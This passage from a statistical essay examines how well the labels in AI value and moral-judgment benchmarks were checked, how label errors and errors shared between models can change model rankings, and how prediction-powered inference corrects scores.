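The scenario is the more relevant unit for one of the dataset's two tests. In that test, a model has to select every option that reflects a given preference, and it scores zero on the scenario if it selects any option with the opposite label. A model that judges every option correctly can therefore score zero on a scenario because of one wrong label. In the other test, the model picks a single option, so a wrong label may not affect its score.

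Annotators also seem to have disagreed about which labels were wrong. The paper reports "97.23% agreement across annotators", but two annotators who each rejected 1.71% of the labels at random would still agree on 96.6% of them, because both would approve nearly everything. If the reported figure is the share of options on which two annotators gave the same verdict, about 0.3% of the labels were rejected by both and about 3.1% by at least one, so only about one rejection in five had the other annotator's support.

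The check is good evidence that gross errors are rare, which is expected because GPT-4o wrote each option to fit one of two opposing labels. It is weaker evidence about options that could reasonably fit either label, because the annotators saw the machine's answer before giving their own.

### A tenth of a large dataset

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 listed for 31,000 situations written by people. For example, the values relevant to telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings include honesty and the friend's well-being. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the dataset, or about 21,800 labels, which is so many that sampling error hardly matters. For 91% of these labels, all three workers who judged the label marked it as good.

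If the tenth was a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of labels without unanimous approval is about 8.6% to 9.4%. Each situation has about seven labels, so errors within a situation may be linked, but even if they were perfectly linked, the margin would be only about one percentage point either way. If the errors are independent, rounding the result to a whole percentage adds more uncertainty than sampling does.

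An objection from any one of the three workers was enough to count against a label. If the workers objected independently and equally often, each rejected about 3% of the labels, and a majority rejected about 0.3%. Without that assumption, the share that a majority rejected could be anywhere from zero to 9%.

The workers answered a much more lenient question. They saw GPT-4's explanation along with each label and judged whether the label was relevant and of good quality. For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut them off, a model that Sorensen and colleagues trained on the dataset lists a "duty to express displeasure". A worker could accept that as relevant without believing that any such duty exists. Approval rates for relevance are therefore weak evidence of whether people would have chosen the label themselves, or how much weight they would give it.

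Workers also judged whether GPT-4 was right that a value supports the action, opposes it or could do either. This question has a more definite answer, and unanimous approval was four points lower, at 87%. With a sample of this size, that difference can't be due to chance.

Sorensen and colleagues asked the workers to add any values GPT-4 had missed, and the workers did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because adding a value takes more effort than approving one. But in another experiment in the same paper, people compared GPT-4's lists for 200 test situations with lists from the team's own models, and they rated the three largest models' lists more complete than GPT-4's. People evidently noticed gaps in GPT-4's lists once they saw an alternative, even though crowdworkers had rarely filled such gaps themselves.

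In a further study in the paper, Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people whether they agreed with 683 of the values, rights and duties, and collected about 45 verdicts on each. They found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups. For a contested label, 45 verdicts on agreement are more informative than three on relevance, because they can show how divided people are. With 65,000 verdicts, roughly the number in the main check, a team could have had 45 people judge each of more than 1,400 labels, and the sampling margin would still have been at most about three percentage points.

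### Nineteen disagreements in 100

The fifth check concerns ETHICS, a widely cited benchmark of moral judgment labelled by crowdworkers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), who both have professional training in philosophy, relabelled 100 random items from each of three categories named after moral theories. Each item in the utilitarianism category is a pair of scenarios, and the label marks the more pleasant one. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 19% of the pairs they relabelled.

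Nineteen conflicts in 100 labels give a two-sided interval of 12% to 28% for the conflict rate. That is too wide for a precise estimate, but its lower limit is evidence against a rate of 10% or less. If only 5% of the labels in the category conflicted with the philosophers' judgment, a sample of 100 would contain 19 or more conflicts about once in two million tries. At a rate of 10%, this would happen about once in 220 tries.

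The same sample size is much less useful for showing that labels are good. With 95% confidence, ten or more errors in a sample of 100 show that the error rate is above 5%, and one error or none shows that it is below 5%. Two to nine errors show neither. For a threshold of 1%, four or more errors show that the rate is above it, but even zero errors in 100 can't show that the rate is below it. A small check is therefore a good way to catch a bad dataset early, before a team pays for a larger check.

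The 19% is still only how often the labels conflicted with the judgments of two particular people. Judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant is partly a matter of taste, and training in moral philosophy doesn't obviously make someone better at it. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also found that 17% of the utilitarianism items lacked the context needed for an answer, but they don't say how many of these items are also in the 19%. If all of them are, only 2% of the items have both enough context and a conflicting label, and there is no longer evidence that many labels are plainly wrong. The finding would instead be that many items have no clear answer, which is just as damaging for a benchmark but needs a different fix.

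The audit also found problems that relabelling can't fix. In the deontology category, which is meant to test moral rules, 18% of the items (interval 11% to 27%) could be answered just by knowing what is physically impossible. Such an item doesn't test ethics, even if its label is correct. The paper gives no rate of conflicting labels for deontology or virtue ethics, so the 19% shouldn't be read as an error rate for the whole benchmark.

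### The five checks compared

The last column gives the one-sided upper bound, then the two-sided 95% interval in brackets. The row for Wang and colleagues assumes 3.5 options per scenario and counts each rejected label as a separate scenario.

| Check | Sample | What people judged | Reported result | Rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | 20 of 1,050 scenarios | Is the assigned value relevant to the central decision? | 17 and 16 of 20 approved | 34% (3–38%) and 40% (6–44%) |
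| Huang and colleagues | 80 conversations submitted as feedback, none from the study itself | Is the list of Claude's values acceptable? | 98.8% ± 3.3% | 5.8% (0.03–6.8%), for feedback conversations only |
| Wang and colleagues | 200 random scenarios | Is each option's label right? | 98.29% of options confirmed | 9.5% of scenarios (3.1–10.2%) |
| Sorensen and colleagues | A tenth of the dataset, about 21,800 labels | Is the label relevant and of good quality? | 91% approved by all three workers | 9.3% (8.6–9.4%), if the sample was random and errors are independent |
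| Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin | 100 random pairs from one category | Which scenario is more pleasant? | 19% conflict with the original labels | 27% (12–28%) |

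## How low must the error rate be for a benchmark's results to hold?

A benchmark can tolerate more wrong labels when the differences it measures are large. If one model leads another by 20 points, any error rate below 10% leaves it ahead, wherever the errors fall. A 3-point lead is certain to hold only if the error rate is below 1.5%. These limits assume the worst case, where the leading model makes the same mistakes as the model that labelled the items. If the errors are random, much higher rates do little harm.

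### When the errors are random

Suppose every item has one of two labels, such as "wrong" and "not wrong", and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, regardless of how the tested models answer. A model with true accuracy $a$ scores a point when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong:

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

At an error rate of 5%, a perfect model scores 95%. Models that are 90% and 80% accurate score 86% and 77%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 9. At an error rate of 20%, it shrinks to 6 points. On average, the better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

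A smaller gap between two models takes more items to detect. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated that the number of imperfectly labelled test items worth one perfectly labelled item can be surprisingly low. For a comparison of two models on the same items, the number is about $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate of the labels. That is 1.2 items at an error rate of 5% and 1.6 at 10%.

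Random errors can still favour the worse model by chance, but this is rare in a dataset of reasonable size. Suppose two models answer 100 of 1,000 items differently, and the better one is right on 60 of those. With 5% random errors, the worse model would come out ahead about once in 30,000 datasets. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, tested this by randomly flipping its model judge's labels 1,000 times, at the observed rate of disagreement and at higher rates. The average rank correlation with the original ranking was between 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias.

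### When a tested model repeats the labeller's mistakes

A 3% error rate in the labels can put two equally accurate models six percentage points apart. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and two models each answer 900 items correctly. The first model repeats all 30 of the labeller's mistakes and gets a point for each, so it scores 93%. The second answers those 30 items correctly but gets no points for them, so it scores 87%.

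An error rate of $e$ can raise or lower any score by up to $e$, so it can change the gap between two models by up to $2e$. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the same limit for models that judge other models. Since the best models often differ by only a few points, they conclude that a judge would need to agree with the true score on more than 99% of items to guarantee the right order, unless we know something about its errors.

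Dorner and colleagues also show that a ranking can reverse completely. Suppose a labeller is right on 90% of two-choice items, and every tested model is right on all of those and on some of the rest. A model with a true accuracy of 92% disagrees with the labeller on 2% of items, so it scores 98%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% disagrees on 9% and scores 91%. When they used answers from Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to grade the ten best models on a well-known knowledge test, the ranking changed a lot but did not reverse.

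A model tested on its own labels has an advantage. The Russian value texts, for example, include only texts that ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini labeled the same way. If they answer as they did the first time, both models will score 100%, even though both human annotators picked a different value from the machine label on 5% of the texts. A very high score can also show that a model shares the mistakes in the labels. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that scores 98% must have matched at least three fifths of those wrong labels.

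Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Using one model's answers as the key inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of stronger ones.

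In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that recent models' errors overlap even more. They had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each model was 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, a model that is 92% accurate repeats about 60% of an equally accurate labeller's mistakes, compared with the 8% expected by chance. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the models were 71% accurate on average, and the correlation was 0.60. Labelling by majority vote among such models therefore removes few of their shared errors.

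Labelling errors distort a comparison when some tested models share more of the labeller's mistakes than others do. If all the models share them equally, their scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. The average error correlation was 0.56 among those three models and 0.42 across all pairs of leading models from different companies. If a labeller and two tested models are each 92% accurate, and the tested models' errors correlate with the labeller's at 0.56 and 0.42, their scores will be about two points apart. The worst case for an 8% error rate is a gap of 16 points, which is probably too pessimistic for most pairs of leading models, but the lead in question is often only two points.

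There is less evidence about moral judgments, but it points the same way. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, describes two people's acts and asks which person is morally better. In five comparisons, one person had done something heroic and something slightly wrong, and the other had done two small good deeds. In each, the ratings of all ten tested models favoured the same person, while 25 human participants chose that person only 62% of the time overall. If one of the models had supplied the "correct" answers to these five items, the other nine would have scored 100% and the average participant 62%.

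Correct labels don't guarantee a fair benchmark either, because items written by a model can be biased in its favour. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write test items and score the answers, mainly for machine translation. The bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first. It came partly from the scoring and partly from the items, which reflected the style of the model that wrote them. A spot check of labels can't detect the bias that comes from the items.

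### From the size of a lead to the size of a check

The worst case gives a simple rule. For a lead of $G$ to be safe, the upper bound on the error rate has to be below $G/2$. With no errors in the sample, the bound is about $3/n$, so the team needs about $6/G$ checks:

| Lead to be interpreted | Error rate must be below | Checks needed if none are wrong | Checks needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
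| 20 points | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 10 points | 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 5 points | 2.5% | 119 | 188 |
| 3 points | 1.5% | 199 | 315 |
| 2 points | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1 point | 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

If five of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 10.2%, so label errors could reverse any lead smaller than about 20 points. The rule covers only label errors. To judge which model would do better on new items, readers also have to allow for chance in which items the benchmark includes.

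A team comparing two particular models learns much more by checking only the items on which their answers differ. When the answers match, a wrong label changes both scores equally, so the gap stays the same. Suppose two models answer 200 of 2,000 items differently, and the first matches the label on 130 of those and the second on 70, which gives the first a three-point lead. If people check all 200 and judge them correctly, the team knows the exact gap on this benchmark. A check of about 200 items drawn at random from the whole benchmark would confirm the lead only if it found no errors.

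However, the team has to repeat the work for each pair of models, and the error rate among the 200 items doesn't apply to the whole dataset because they are not a random sample.

### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

In the best-known study of this question, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets. They had people review the flagged items or a sample of them, and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. They then compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet using the original and the corrected labels. Despite the paper's title, the ranking on the full test set was essentially unchanged.

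On the mislabelled images alone, NASNet, a large classifier, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. A likely reason is that the larger classifiers had learned the systematic mistakes in their training data and repeated them in the test.

Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random to raise the share of mislabelled ones. When that share rose from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, a rise of about five percentage points reversed a similar pair. A modest rise can reorder models, but only models that were already close or that differ in how they handle the mislabelled items. The stability of the full ranking is also less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison left the labels the software had not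 flagged as they were, and experts later found problems with 16% of them.

Later image studies also found that correcting labels changes scores more than rankings. Guo found that accepting the corrected labels on a set of hard images raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%, while the rankings before and after had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.90. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. False positives almost doubled for most models on one part of the test, but the rankings stayed roughly the same. A claim such as "this model gives the right moral verdict 90% of the time" therefore needs better labels than a claim that one model is well ahead of another.

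Each of the 229 acts in Moral Composition Arena has a foundation label, which names the moral foundation involved, such as care or loyalty, and an intensity label, which rates how good or bad the act is. Only the intensity labels are described as the work of a language model. The human verdict matched 198 of the foundation labels (86.5%) and 207 of the intensity labels (90.4%). These rates have no sampling error because people checked every act.

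The labels only sort acts into groups, so an error rate of 9.6% is less serious here than it would be in an answer key. The main result is that models rate a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, by an average of 35.0 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. The benchmark builds all its two-act descriptions from 20 of the 229 acts, and two of those 20 had an intensity label that conflicted with the human verdict.

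Those two labels affected 31 of the 160 descriptions. Regrouping the descriptions by the human labels changed the group sizes from 20 and 10 to 13 and 19, but the difference in ratings stayed almost the same, at 36.9 points. Leaving out the 31 descriptions gave a difference of 40.6 points. The difference was positive for all ten models each time. This is better evidence than a low error rate would have been, because it tests the result itself. It doesn't cover the benchmark's comparison of moral foundations, which relies on the other set of labels. Acts labelled "authority" average only 10 points more than those labelled "loyalty", and 13.5% of the foundation labels conflict with the human majority.

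### Correcting the score instead of certifying the labels

A team that has human verdicts on a random sample can also use them to correct a model's score. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by scoring the model on the machine labels and then adding the average correction found in the checked sample. Let $\tilde s_i$ be 1 if the tested model's answer to item $i$ matches the machine label and 0 if not, and let $s_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ unchecked items and $n$ checked ones, the estimate and its variance are

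$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (s_j - \tilde s_j), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 dilemmas with two-way labels, and people check 200 at random. On the other 1,800, the model matches the machine label 85% of the time. The checkers find ten wrong labels. The model had answered eight of those items correctly but was marked wrong, and it had answered two incorrectly but was marked right. Correcting the labels therefore raises its score on the sample by six items, or three percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 85% + 3% = 88%.

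This estimate has a standard error of 1.8 points. The human labels alone would give 89% (178 of 200), with a standard error of 2.2 points. A refined version averages the two estimates, using the weight that minimises the variance. Here it gives 88.4% with a standard error of 1.5 points, about as precise as 440 human labels alone. If the team used the same check only to certify the labels, ten errors in 200 would give an upper bound of 8.3% on their error rate, and the model's score could be wrong by up to 8.3 points in either direction.

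The method works even if the tested model shares the labeller's mistakes, because the team measures the correction separately for each model. But it needs a random sample from the same pool, and it assumes the human labels are correct. Like the Wald interval, it also fails when the checkers find no errors, because the estimated correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The exact bound is safer to report in that case.

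The machine labels are less useful when the gap between two models is small. Suppose the two models answer 10% of the 2,000 items differently, and a quarter of the labels on those items are wrong. After 200 random checks, the corrected gap has a standard error of about two points, so a 3-point lead remains in doubt. Checking the 200 items on which the models differ would show which one scores higher on the benchmark.

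Dorner and colleagues prove that if the labeller is no more accurate than the tested model, the method helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, however many machine labels it uses. In their experiments with older models, the gain exceeded this limit only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. In the example above, the gain is slightly more than double because the labeller, at 95%, is more accurate than the tested model. As new models improve and a benchmark's labels stay fixed, its labels will save less human work.

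*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. It develops a version for rankings in which earlier human votes help decide which two models people compare next. The basic version is enough for a moral benchmark with a fixed list of items, if the team publishes the human verdict on each checked item. Anyone who tests a new model can then calculate that model's correction without more human checks.
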